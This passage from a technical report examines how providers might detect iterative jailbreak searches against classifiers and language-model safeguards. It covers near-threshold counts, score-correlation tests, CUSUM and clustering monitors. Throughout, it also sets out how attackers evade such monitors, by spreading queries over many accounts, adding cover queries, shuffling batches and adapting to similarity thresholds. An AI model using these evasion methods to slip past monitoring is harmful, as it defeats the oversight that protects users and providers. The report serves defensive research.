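Their more specific alternative is to look for line searches, such as bisection, which they say nearly all oracle attacks on watermarks use. The images in a line search are all mixtures of the same two, so any one of them can be almost predicted from two others, wherever it lies relative to the boundary, whereas honest users' images are largely unrelated. They estimate that checking every subset of only 50 queries for such a relation would take more than 892 years of computation, so they instead measure how strongly the queries vary together. If some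 queries are nearly mixtures of others, the covariance matrix of the queries has at least one unusually small eigenvalue, meaning that some weighted combination of the queries hardly varies.

With artificial signals of 400 numbers each, the line-search test could find three queries on a line among 297 cover queries. It was less effective on small blocks cut from 1,338 real photographs. In batches of eight queries, half of them cover, the results for honest and malicious batches overlapped a good deal. Tondi and colleagues used small blocks partly to make the overlap visible, and larger blocks improved the separation. The line-search test needs fewer attack queries than the closeness test, but it uses the content of the queries rather than their scores. It also requires mixing two inputs, which makes sense for pictures but not for prompts.

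### Counting queries near the edges of a decision tree

In *Forgotten Siblings* (2018), Quiring, Arp and Rieck took the closeness test from watermarking and used it to protect decision trees, which are machine-learning models that classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether a petal is longer than a certain length. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs.

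The attacker in this experiment wants to copy the tree, not to get a forbidden input past it. Tramèr and colleagues had shown how to copy trees on BigML, an online machine-learning service that returned a confidence score with each answer. The attacker used the scores to tell the leaves apart, then found the edges of every leaf by bisecting along each feature. This attacker also searches for boundaries but has to find all of them, whereas a jailbreak needs only one gap, so the defender has more time to detect the attack.

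The defence adds a margin along the inside edges of each leaf. In *Fraternal Twins*, an earlier version of the paper, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) set the margin's width by estimating how densely the training data in a leaf cover each feature. The margin starts where the density drops below a chosen level. It is narrow where many training examples lie close to an edge, because honest queries will probably fall there too, and it can be wide where few do. The defender can thus control how often an honest query lands in the margin.

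For each leaf, the defence divides the number of queries in the margin by the number of all queries in that leaf. It then averages over the leaves:

φ = (1 / number of leaves) × the sum of (queries in the leaf's margin / all queries in the leaf)

The alarm goes off when φ exceeds 0.3, a level the researchers chose by cross-validation (testing different levels on held-back parts of the data). The 2018 version describes the ratio slightly differently, as queries inside the margin divided by queries outside it. By that description, the alarm goes off when more than about 23% of queries are inside the margin, not 30%.

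Averaging over leaves makes the ratio hard to dilute. Suppose a tree has two leaves, and 2 of 20 queries in one and 3 of 5 in the other fall in the margin. A fifth of all queries are in a margin, but φ is the average of 0.10 and 0.60, which is 0.35, so the alarm goes off. Another 100 harmless queries to the busier leaf would only lower φ to 0.31. To hide, the attacker has to send cover queries to nearly every leaf, including those they haven't located yet.

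Quiring and colleagues tested the defence on five small public datasets. They used half of each dataset to build the tree and set the margins, and the other half as an honest user's queries. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the number of queries the attacker needed to copy all of an undefended tree, and what the attacker had obtained when the defence blocked access. In the last two columns, the attacker sends 40 cover queries for each attack query.

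| Dataset | Queries to copy the whole tree, no defence | Queries before the block | Leaves copied before the block | Leaves copied with random cover | Leaves copied with cover from 20% of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 38 | 9% | 100% | 91% |
| Carseats | 871 | 148 | 20% | 46% | 87% |
| College | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8% | 64% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 48% | 92% |
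| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 11% | 91% |

Without cover queries, the attacker never obtained more than a fifth of the leaves. The Iris trees, which classify flowers, had fewer than five leaves on average, so 9% means most attacks on them ended without a single complete leaf. The attacker was blocked after about a third of the full attack on Iris, but after only about a tenth on College and Wine Quality.

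For the honest queries, φ was never higher than 0.2 at the end of the sequence, so the defence raised no false alarms. The gap between 0.2 and 0.3 is encouraging, but five datasets with five repetitions make only 25 honest sequences. Even if these were independent, no alarms in 25 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in nine. The honest queries also came from the same data as the training examples, which favours a margin built from those examples. The researchers report only the final ratio, but in a service that checks φ after every query, the ratio would fluctuate at the start, when a single query in the margin of an otherwise empty leaf gives that leaf a ratio of 1.

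Random cover queries helped the attacker on some trees but not others. The attacker copied the whole Iris tree with about 4,400 queries in total, despite the paper's general statement that the whole tree could not be extracted. On Carseats and Orange Juice, random cover more than doubled the share of leaves copied, to nearly half. On College and Wine Quality it made no difference, even with tens of thousands of queries against Wine Quality. Random values probably missed most of the leaves in those larger trees, so they did little to lower the average.

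Leaked training data weakened the defence much more, because the attacker could use it to learn where honest queries fall. With 40 cover queries drawn from a tenth of the training data, the attacker copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves. With a fifth of the data the range was 64% to 92%, and with half of it the attacker copied every tree completely. With only one cover query per attack query, however, even an attacker with half the training data copied no more than 30% of the leaves.

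The experiment therefore supports counting as a defense against attackers who don't know what ordinary traffic looks like. Its margin is a distance between inputs, not a range of scores. A decision tree gives the same score throughout a leaf, so a band of scores could not have distinguished queries near the edge of a leaf from those in the middle.

### Near-ties in image classifiers, and whether to count a number or a share

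Boundary Detection, an existing defence for image classifiers that Lee and colleagues describe, uses the classifier's scores to flag accounts that send many queries close to the decision boundary. A query counts as close when the two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities, for example 0.46 for "tiger cat" and 0.44 for "lynx".

Pictures from honest users should seldom produce near-ties. *Closing the Gap* (2023) points out that the usual way of training a classifier rewards confident predictions, so the classifier tends to be confident about pictures that resemble its training data. On the decision boundary two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. An attacker who bisects towards the boundary therefore has to send low-confidence pictures.

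Boundary Detection also avoids a weakness of defences that look for similar queries. Lee and colleagues warn that such defences may wrongly flag a series of stills from a surveillance camera. Boundary Detection counts only near-ties, so it doesn't count similar stills that the classifier is confident about. A camera pointed at something ambiguous could still cause false alarms, because every frame could be a near-tie.

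Lee and colleagues object that an attacker near the boundary is already close to success. This objection fits score-based attacks, which may end at the boundary. It applies less well to HopSkipJump. An attacker using that method makes most queries near the boundary, so a count of near-threshold queries has time to build up.

Boundary Detection uses a count per account, while the decision-tree defence uses a share. The searches in the previous section show what each would miss. Bisection made only four near-threshold queries, too few for most alarms based on a count, but they were 80% of its allowed queries. The search in small steps made 98, which were only 15% of its allowed queries. An honest user of the invented classifier with as many allowed requests as the small-step search would have about five in the band, so both 98 and 15% look suspicious. But an honest user with 12,000 requests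 would also have about 96, and one whose only request scored 0.70 would have a share of 100%.

The batch test avoids both mistakes because it compares the count with what chance would produce in the same number of honest requests. It is still less reliable for the classifier whose score rises ten times as steeply. With that classifier, the search in small steps produced nine near-threshold queries among 513 allowed ones. If honest requests fell in the band at the usual rate, an honest user would have nine or more in 513 about one time in 40.

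Harmless cover queries lower the share of an attacker's queries that score near the threshold but don't change the number, so an attacker can't use them to hide from a simple count. Using several accounts would get round the count, so it matters whether a defender can link queries from different accounts.

### What would differ for language models

There appears to be no published test of near-threshold counts on language-model traffic. The nearest result is in *NeuronFuzz* (2026), which describes a detector that treats a mid-range harm score on a single prompt as a sign of a jailbreak. In the paper's tests, the detector caught an average of 88% of successful jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of the other prompts. This suggests that successful jailbreaks can produce mid-range scores, at least for that detector and those prompts, but it doesn't show that the unsuccessful attempts before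 them do. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) deals with groups of queries, but the monitor it examines receives each query's text with a verdict of 1 or 0 instead of a graded score, so it has no near-threshold scores to count.

The results from other systems may not carry over, because prompts have no fixed measure of distance from the threshold. A watermark defender can calculate how far an image lies from the boundary, and an attacker who keeps halving that distance will eventually land inside the margin. A text prompt that scores 0.78 isn't necessarily a small edit away from being blocked, so an attacker may cross the threshold without ever landing in the near-threshold band. A search as long as UK AISI's would provide plenty of queries to count, but the number of queries doesn't show whether their scores gather near the threshold.

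Uncalibrated scores make it harder to choose the band. A provider could copy the decision-tree defence and set the band from its own traffic, for instance by making it just wide enough to contain 0.8% of honest requests. That would control false alarms whether or not a score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of harm. But if the classifier gives nearly all honest requests a score below 0.02, the band might have to stretch from 0.80 down to 0.05 to contain 0.8% of them. It would then contain mostly requests that the classifier rates as harmless, so "near-threshold" would no longer describe it.

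Cover queries are probably easier to produce for a chatbot than for a decision tree. The tree's attacker needed leaked data to imitate honest users, but anyone can write ordinary prompts or take them from a public collection such as WildChat. A chatbot also has no leaves, so a provider that calculated one ratio for a whole account would lose the protection that averaging over leaves gave. Although this is untested, the provider could divide requests by topic and calculate a ratio for each, so that cooking questions could not dilute a run of near-threshold chemistry questions.

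Honest users whose work involves borderline requests may be the largest obstacle. The batch calculation gives every honest request the same chance of falling in the band, but a security researcher or a toxicologist will probably send many borderline requests while most people send none. If 10% of a user's requests to the invented classifier fall in the band, an alarm set at seven would go off in about 88% of that user's batches of 100, compared with about 0.002% for an average honest user. Borderline requests also tend to come in runs. Someone who is wrongly refused will often reword the question and try again, and may produce several scores just above and just below the threshold within a few minutes, much as an attacker would.

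## Can the order of scores give an earlier warning than their level?

A count of near-threshold queries can't rise until the attacker nears the threshold. Lee and colleagues argue that this may be too late, because an attacker that close can finish the search from another account or on a substitute model. They propose looking at the order of the scores instead, because each score in a search should resemble the ones just before it, even when all the scores are far above the threshold.

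In the random search described earlier, for example, neighbouring scores tend to be both high at the start and both low later on.

### How to measure correlation over time

The method has two phases. The first groups similar queries, as the next section explains. The second begins when a group has at least 15 queries. It takes the class the classifier gave the first picture and lists that class's score for every picture in the group, in order of arrival. If the classifier labeled the first picture "tiger cat", the list contains every picture's "tiger cat" score, whatever the picture's own label. A safeguard with a single harm score could list that score instead.

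The second phase then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation over time. Let s₁ to sₙ be the n scores and m their average. The autocorrelation at lag k measures how closely each score resembles the one k places later:

ρₖ = [sum of (sₜ − m)(sₜ₊ₖ − m) for t from 1 to n − k] / [sum of (sₜ − m)² for t from 1 to n]

It is positive when scores k places apart tend to be on the same side of the average, and negative when they tend to be on opposite sides. The test combines the first h lags into one number:

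Q = n(n + 2) × [ρ₁²/(n − 1) + ρ₂²/(n − 2) + … + ρₕ²/(n − h)]

Dividing by n − k adjusts for the smaller number of pairs at longer lags. The p-value is the probability that uncorrelated scores would produce a Q at least this large, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. Lee and colleagues flag the group as an attack if the p-value is below 0.025.

They don't report how many lags they used. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* recommends about ln(n) lags for n scores, which is two lags for ten scores and three for 15. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, ran the test on series of 20 random numbers and found that its false alarm rate stayed reasonably close to the intended rate with up to about five lags.

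Suppose an attacker's first ten queries to the invented classifier get these scores:

0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92

The average is 0.95, and the differences from it, in hundredths, are 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, −2, −1, −3 and −3. Their squares add up to 46. Multiplying each difference by the next and adding the results gives 29, so ρ₁ = 29/46 = 0.63. Multiplying each by the one two places later gives 20, so ρ₂ = 20/46 = 0.43. Then

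Q = 10 × 12 × (0.63²/9 + 0.43²/8) ≈ 8.1

With two lags, the p-value is e^(−Q/2), or about 0.017, so the test flags the sequence. This formula is only approximate for so few scores, and Lee and colleagues would wait for five more. The classifier has blocked all ten queries, and none scored near 0.80, so a count of near-threshold queries would be zero.

The same ten scores in a different order can give a very different result. In the order 0.95, 0.98, 0.92, 0.94, 0.97, 0.98, 0.93, 0.95, 0.92, 0.96, Q is only about 1.5 and the p-value is 0.48.

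### The experiment on image classifiers

Lee and colleagues tested the method on one classifier for ImageNet and another for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose the cut-off using sequences of 15 queries from Square Attack. A cut-off of 0.01 caught 52% of the attack sequences, 0.02 caught 98%, and 0.025 caught all of them while flagging 2% of sequences of randomly chosen benign pictures. That 2% is about the rate expected from the definition of a p-value when scores are uncorrelated. It doesn't measure how often the method would flag benign sequences whose scores are correlated.

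The main test used five attacks. Three were decision-based (the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a version of HopSkipJump that can evade some similarity detectors) and two were score-based (Square Attack and SimBA). For each attack, the researchers took the first 50 queries from each of 20 searches and mixed them with 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 stills from cameras. They compared their method with Blacklight, an earlier defence that relies on similarity alone. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

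| Defence | Attack queries detected, CIFAR-10 | Honest queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries detected, ImageNet | Honest queries flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The column headings follow the definitions that Lee and colleagues give at the start of their experiments. Next to the results, they instead define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, which can't be right because the two rates would then add up to 100%. The 6% is an average, although the paper's abstract calls it a maximum. The rate on ImageNet ranged from 3% for Square Attack to 9% for the Boundary Attack, and Lee and colleagues attribute it to pictures with overlapping backgrounds.

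At default settings, Blacklight's false alarms came mostly from the camera stills. Stills made up 29% of the benign pictures, so flagging every still and nothing else would give a false positive rate of 29%. With fewer stills, Blacklight would have had a much lower false positive rate.

On average, the two-phase method identified an attack within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The ImageNet average is close to the maximum, since the test included only 50 queries from each search. The 100% detection rate must therefore include queries that the classifier had already answered before the alarm.

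Whether 45 queries is early depends on the attack. Lee and colleagues estimate that HopSkipJump needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries without a defence, and the Boundary Attack 30,000 to 35,000. But Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a median of only 11 queries for Square Attack on a ResNet-50, the type of ImageNet classifier that Lee and colleagues used. At least half of those attacks would end before the group had the 15 queries that the test requires.

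Query similarity alone can also raise an alarm sooner. *Blacklight* (2020) reports often detecting attacks after only a handful of queries, when the attacks need several thousand. The two-phase method has to collect a group of similar queries before it can test their scores, so the score test can reduce false alarms but can't detect an attack sooner than the grouping could.

The experiment also does not show whether the order of scores gives an earlier warning than their level. Lee and colleagues criticise Boundary Detection as too late, but they did not run it on the same queries. Their evidence that the correlation appears early is the detection times above and a plot of scores from an attack.

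### Honest people also produce trends

In a second test, Lee and colleagues made 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four types: attacks, unrelated pictures, copies of one picture with random noise added, and successive camera stills. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 non-attack sequences. Blacklight at default settings also flagged every attack sequence, but it flagged 197 of the non-attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet.

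Most of those honest sequences were easy for the score test. Unrelated pictures rarely get past the grouping phase. Each noisy copy adds fresh noise to the same original, so the copies' scores should not depend on one another. Only the successive stills could easily have shown a trend, and they didn't. (In the main test the researchers had shuffled the stills, which would have removed any trend.) Footage from a camera filming at dusk might give a different result.

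Scores become correlated whenever somebody makes each query by modifying the previous one, as people do when they reword a prompt, even if they don't use the classifier's answers. Q also depends only on the pattern of the scores, not on their level or the size of the changes. If we subtract 0.90 from every score in the worked example, the sequence falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and the p-value is still 0.017. An honest user whose harmless prompt became slightly more harmless with each revision would therefore set off the same alarm as the attacker. A provider could ignore sequences with low scores, but it would then be relying on level as well as order.

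Even resending a prompt can produce a correlation. Suppose a user sends one prompt five times, scoring 0.70 each time, and then sends a reworded version five times, scoring 0.60 each time. ρ₁ is 0.7, ρ₂ is 0.4, and the p-value is about 0.011.

Real users repeat themselves. *RAW* (2026) matched refused prompts in chat logs with similar prompts that the model had answered. In one set of 739 matched pairs, 455 were nearly identical, and the typical pattern was a user sending the same text again. Some of these users were not honest, since one of the examples is a well-known jailbreak template. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes a user who gradually stopped writing "please", introductory phrases and punctuation over seven sessions. Neither paper measured how harm scores changed from one version to the next, so the share of honest users whose scores show a trend is unknown.

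### Some searches have little order to detect

The order test also misses some attacks. In the ten-query bisection described earlier, the scores jump back and forth across the threshold. Their Q is about 1.7 and the p-value is 0.43, so the test would not flag them. The count of near-threshold queries raised an alarm at the eighth query, so in this example the level of the scores gives the earlier warning.

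HopSkipJump is harder to judge because its queries change during the search. When any wrong label will do, Chen and colleagues, who designed the attack, start by mixing more and more random noise into the picture until its label changes, which should produce a clear trend in the scores. They then run a bisection, followed by the first batch of 100 small random changes around a boundary point. Lee and colleagues used the first 50 queries of each search. If their searches began in the same way, the test mostly measured the start-up and at most half of the first batch, rather than the thousands of queries that follow.

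The random changes within a batch are independent, so the order of the scores carries no information. The attacker can send the queries in any order or all at once.

A score-based attacker who estimates gradients leaves a pattern within each batch, because the queries come in pairs on opposite sides of the current picture. If the attacker sends each pair together, one score is usually above the current level and the next below it, so ρ₁ is about −0.5. The test detects this too, because it squares the autocorrelations. The attacker could remove the alternation by sending the batch in random order, which wouldn't make the attack any harder.

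An attacker can shuffle queries only within a batch, because they need the results of one batch to choose the next. The scores in a score-based search would still fall from batch to batch, though a defender might have to wait for several batches to see the decline. A decision-based search stays near the threshold, so its scores may not fall even between batches.

All this is an inference from how the attacks work. Lee and colleagues tested an attack that adapts to defences, but only against the grouping phase. They argue that evading that phase takes so much added noise that the attack becomes useless. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the correlation in the scores.

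### Trends in conversations with language models

Nobody appears to have run the Ljung–Box test on the scores of a language-model safeguard. The closest experiments use CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which looks for scores that stay above their usual level. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, convert the risk score r of each turn in a conversation to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and subtract the average log-odds κ of honest conversations. They add the result to a running total G, which can't fall below zero:

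G after this turn = max(0, G before this turn + log-odds − κ)

Suppose κ is −2, which corresponds to a score of about 0.12, and the alarm goes off when G reaches 3. A turn that scores 0.27 has log-odds of about −1, so it adds about 1 to G. Three such turns in a row set off the alarm, although each scores far below a threshold of 0.80.

Yan and colleagues computed the risk scores from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks, their system raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five guard models that judged each turn separately raised it an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the model complied.

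When G approaches the alarm level, the system also simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with an honest user, and raises the alarm if the two predictions differ enough. Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and found that these simulations accounted for most of the early warning, while CUSUM, which accumulates the scores, mainly prevented false alarms.

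*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports a much worse result for CUSUM. In tests of publicly available jailbreak prompts on six open models, a CUSUM monitor raised no alarm during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. The monitor relies on scores rising once an attack begins, but a request divided into harmless-looking turns produced almost no rise. The attackers had not tried to evade the monitor.

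The two results may differ because the studies summed different kinds of scores. Yan and colleagues trained their scorer on the same kinds of attack conversations they tested it on, and it used activations that reflect the whole conversation so far. Pratap and colleagues summed scores for individual turns. If so, the score's response to a gradual attack matters most, and testing the order of scores can't make up for a lack of response.

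Some attacks on language models may not be gradual. *ADVERSA* (2026) tracked scores over conversations in which an attacker kept pressing a model without success. The scores varied at first and then settled towards refusal, with no steady rise. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that jailbreaks over several turns succeed about as often as the same number of separate attempts. An attacker who makes independent attempts may send hundreds of high-scoring prompts without producing any correlation that the Ljung–Box test could detect.

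## How can a defender tell which queries belong to one search?

Counts, shares and correlations are all calculated from a set of scores, so a provider has to decide which queries to include. In the examples so far, the provider already knew which queries belonged to the search. In practice, an attacker's queries arrive mixed with everyone else's, possibly from many accounts.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors in grouping queries. A provider can split one attacker's queries across several lists, or merge unrelated people's queries into one. The paper is about harmful tasks that an attacker divides into harmless-looking requests, but both errors also affect tests on classifier scores.

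An attacker can hide a search by splitting it across accounts. The ten blocked queries in the previous section, whose scores fell from 0.98 to 0.92, together gave a p-value of about 0.017, low enough to raise the alarm. If the attacker alternates them between two accounts and the provider tests each account separately, the p-values are about 0.29 and 0.59, and neither raises the alarm. Five scores are too few for the test, but an attacker with many accounts can keep each account's list that short.

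Merging different people's requests into one list can hide a search or create a false alarm. If honest requests that score around 0.02 arrive at random between the attacker's, the scores jump up and down as the sender changes, and these jumps hide a fall of 0.06 in the attacker's scores. If one person asks ten cooking questions and another then asks ten chemistry questions that score a little higher, the combined list is strongly correlated, although neither person's scores had a trend.

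A provider could avoid grouping queries by testing all its traffic at once. Suppose the invented classifier receives a million honest requests a day. About 8,000 fall in the near-threshold band, and chance typically moves that number by about 90 either way. A bisection adds only four requests to the band, too few to notice against that variation. A HopSkipJump search might add as many as 800, which would stand out on an ordinary day, but a 10% rise in borderline questions before a chemistry exam would have the same effect. The provider also wouldn't know whose requests to examine. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a more flexible test of this kind, which compares a whole batch of prompts with ordinary traffic. One difficulty the paper lists is that honest prompts heavily dilute the attacker's.

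### Why accounts are not enough

The simplest method is to group queries by account. Chen and colleagues did this in their image defence, assuming that each new account would require a phone number, a credit card, a fee or something similar. Their defence closes an account when it detects a search. They expected attackers to continue from new accounts, so they measured success by how many accounts an attacker would need.

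Some attackers control many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The Hacker News (2026) reported the case in February. The customers were Chinese AI companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to find a way past a classifier, but a similar network could support such a search. If the roughly 660,000 queries that UK AISI's search made against Anthropic's classifiers were spread evenly over 20,000 accounts, each account would send about 33 queries.

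Resold access also causes the opposite error. When several customers share an account, a list of its queries mixes together the queries of all of them. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers end up with the same person, since each set may include requests that the other lacks.

### Grouping images by how similar they look

An attacker searching for an adversarial image keeps submitting slightly altered versions of the same picture, so a defender can try to group queries by their content. According to Hooda and colleagues, a typical stateful defence reduces each query to a set of features, stores earlier queries, and reacts when a new query's similarity to a stored one exceeds a threshold.

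Chen and colleagues trained a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers. The training minimised

distance(a, a′)² + max(0, m² − distance(b, c)²)

Here a and a′ are the encodings of a picture and an altered copy, such as one that is slightly rotated or brighter, and b and c are the encodings of two different pictures. Minimising distance(a, a′) brings the encodings of the picture and its copy closer together. The other term pushes the encodings of different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches m, and is zero at any greater distance.

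For each new picture, the defence finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the defence treats the account as an attacker's. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would cause a detection if somebody sent them all in random order. Comparing each picture with more earlier ones let them use a stricter threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levelled off at around 50. A larger number also delays detection, because the defence can't flag an account until it has that many earlier pictures to compare.

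They tested the defence on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and caused 288 detections. An attack that estimates gradients from labels alone took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 detections. Both averaged one detection every 51 queries, so the defence caught each new account almost as soon as it could. Every attack still succeeded, because the experiment let the attacker continue from a new account after each detection. The defence therefore protects the classifier only by making the attacker use 288 or 6,377 accounts. An attacker who sent only 33 queries from each account would cause no detections.

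Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that disguised each picture before sending it. The most successful of these worked 76% of the time and caused only 97 detections. If the defence stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account would need more than a year to avoid all 97 detections, even if they knew when to pause.

The researchers behind *Blacklight* assumed that accounts are cheap, so they compared each picture with earlier ones from all users. Comparing whole pictures would be far too slow. They needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. Blacklight instead gives each picture a fingerprint of 50 numbers, which it computes in four steps:

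1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for the larger ImageNet pictures.
3. It puts each run through a hash function, which produces a random-looking number that is always the same for the same input. A secret value added to the input stops outsiders from calculating the result.
4. It keeps the 50 numbers that come first in numerical order.

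A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which make 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, so on average it replaces fewer than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. If a new picture shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any earlier picture, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack and rejects it.

With this setting, fewer than 0.1% of honest test pictures matched an earlier one. Lowering the requirement from 25 shared numbers to 15 raised the rate to 0.74% on CIFAR-10. Blacklight was tested against five attacks on four image collections and detected every run. It needed an average of 2 to 7 queries, or 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

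*Blacklight* also tested the defence by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10. That defence caught between 1% and 2% of the queries in each attack, while Blacklight caught between 69% and almost 100%. Attackers who kept going succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the older defence. The comparison is harsh on the older defence, which clears its records after each detection and needs 50 new queries before it can react again. It therefore can't catch more than about 2% of an attacker's queries, and it relies on closing accounts to stop the attacker. The comparison leaves out the effect of closing accounts, but that effect is close to zero against a network of 20,000 accounts.

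Blacklight's low false positive rate applies to unrelated pictures. As described earlier, camera stills often set it off, and Lee and colleagues use similarity only to group queries before testing their scores. Before comparing two pictures, their method randomly rounds the pixel values using a secret value, so it is harder for an attacker to predict which changes will count as different. This matters because the scores don't help if the attacker's queries never end up in the same group.

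### Attackers can learn how different their queries must be

When a defence rejects a query or closes an account, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits about the encoder from each closed account, and expected that exploiting this would take thousands of accounts. Blacklight rejects the query instead of closing the account, so an attacker gets similar information without losing the account.

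In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information to build an adaptive attack. The attacker uses the defence's reactions to find out how different the queries have to be, then keeps them at least that different for the rest of the search. The researchers tested the attack on four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. Earlier attacks had almost never succeeded against the best of the four, but the strongest adaptive versions succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, on several datasets. The researchers then tried several changes to the defences, but the success rate stayed high.

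Other researchers responded with defences that they said stopped this attack completely. *AdvQDet* (2024) uses a more robust encoder. It detected six adaptive attacks after about three queries on average and reduced their success to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries in a network and judges the whole group. The paper argues that comparing single pairs causes false alarms, because two honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that an attacker can adjust each query to stay just under a fixed similarity threshold. A third defence, GWAD, compares the changes from one query to the next.

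Ali, Azad and colleagues retested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (June 2026). The table shows the highest success rates they measured when each pixel value could change by at most 5% or 9% of its range.

| Defence | Attack success, changes up to 5% | Attack success, changes up to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| GWAD | over 99% | not reported |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 67.5% | 96.0% |
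| AdvQDet | 39.0% | 75.5% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | 21.5% | 49.0% |

All of these figures except GWAD's include repeated attempts, with up to 21 restarts for AdvQDet. Ali and colleagues allowed restarts because a real defence has to clear its records now and then, and a patient attacker can wait for that. Cropping each picture at random before processing it helped, but the attack still worked about half the time at the higher limit. The attackers in these tests could see the classifier's scores, which users normally can't, so the percentages may overstate the danger to a deployed safeguard.

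Ali and colleagues also measured AdvQDet's false positives on pictures of traffic signs. At one setting, 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs matched a sign of a different type, and at a stricter setting 73% still did. For stop signs, which look less like other signs, the rates were 16% and 0.5%. A similarity threshold that works on varied photographs can therefore produce many false positives when honest users send similar images.

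### Grouping prompts into clusters

An attacker can reword a request until few of the original words remain, so a defender has to compare prompts by meaning. The defender also can't assume that a group of similar prompts is an attack, because thousands of people may ask a chatbot for help with the same homework.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups prompts from all accounts as they arrive. They designed it for cyberattacks that an attacker splits into innocent-looking pieces and spreads over several accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1. An embedding model then converts the text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

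The system groups earlier requests into clusters and represents each cluster by a centroid, roughly the average of its members' embeddings. It compares a new request only with the centroids, which takes much less time than comparing it with every earlier request. If the request is similar enough to the nearest centroid, it joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

Most requests go no further. In two cases, the system sends the request and the most suspicious earlier members of its cluster to a language model, which reads them together and decides whether to refuse the request. The first is when the request's score is high but not quite high enough for an outright refusal. The second is when the cluster's k highest scores add up to more than a set level and enough of its members have fairly high scores.

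Suppose k is five and the level is 3. Five requests from five accounts that score 0.61, 0.64, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72 on the invented classifier add up to 3.33, so the language model reviews them even though the classifier allowed each one. This system is the closest published one to the early warning that this report examines, because it combines the scores of allowed requests across accounts.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks mixed with ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of the harmful requests in it.

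| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cluster monitor did better in both cases, but caught fewer attacks when there was more honest traffic. At 100 honest conversations per attack conversation, catching 85% of attacks required refusing something in 4.3% of honest conversations. A large provider probably sees far more than 100 honest conversations per attack conversation. These results are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the graded scores contributed, as opposed to the clustering or the language model that reads the cluster.

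The rule about the highest scores has a weakness in large clusters. If 0.8% of honest requests fall in the near-threshold band, a cluster of 100 honest requests contains fewer than one near-threshold request on average, but a cluster of 1,000 contains eight. The five highest scores in the larger cluster would usually exceed the level of 3 just because the topic is popular. A defender could avoid this by comparing the number of near-threshold requests with the number expected for a cluster of that size, as in the batch test described earlier.

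Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. Unexpectedly, the monitor helped catch ordinary jailbreaks as well as divided tasks, because people reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts. It refused harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while activity within a single conversation raised the refusal rate only at first. The exercise also exposed both grouping errors that Sun and colleagues describe in general terms. Some attacks were split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous requests stayed in the records long enough to cause false alarms. The final version checks several related clusters at once and removes duplicates.

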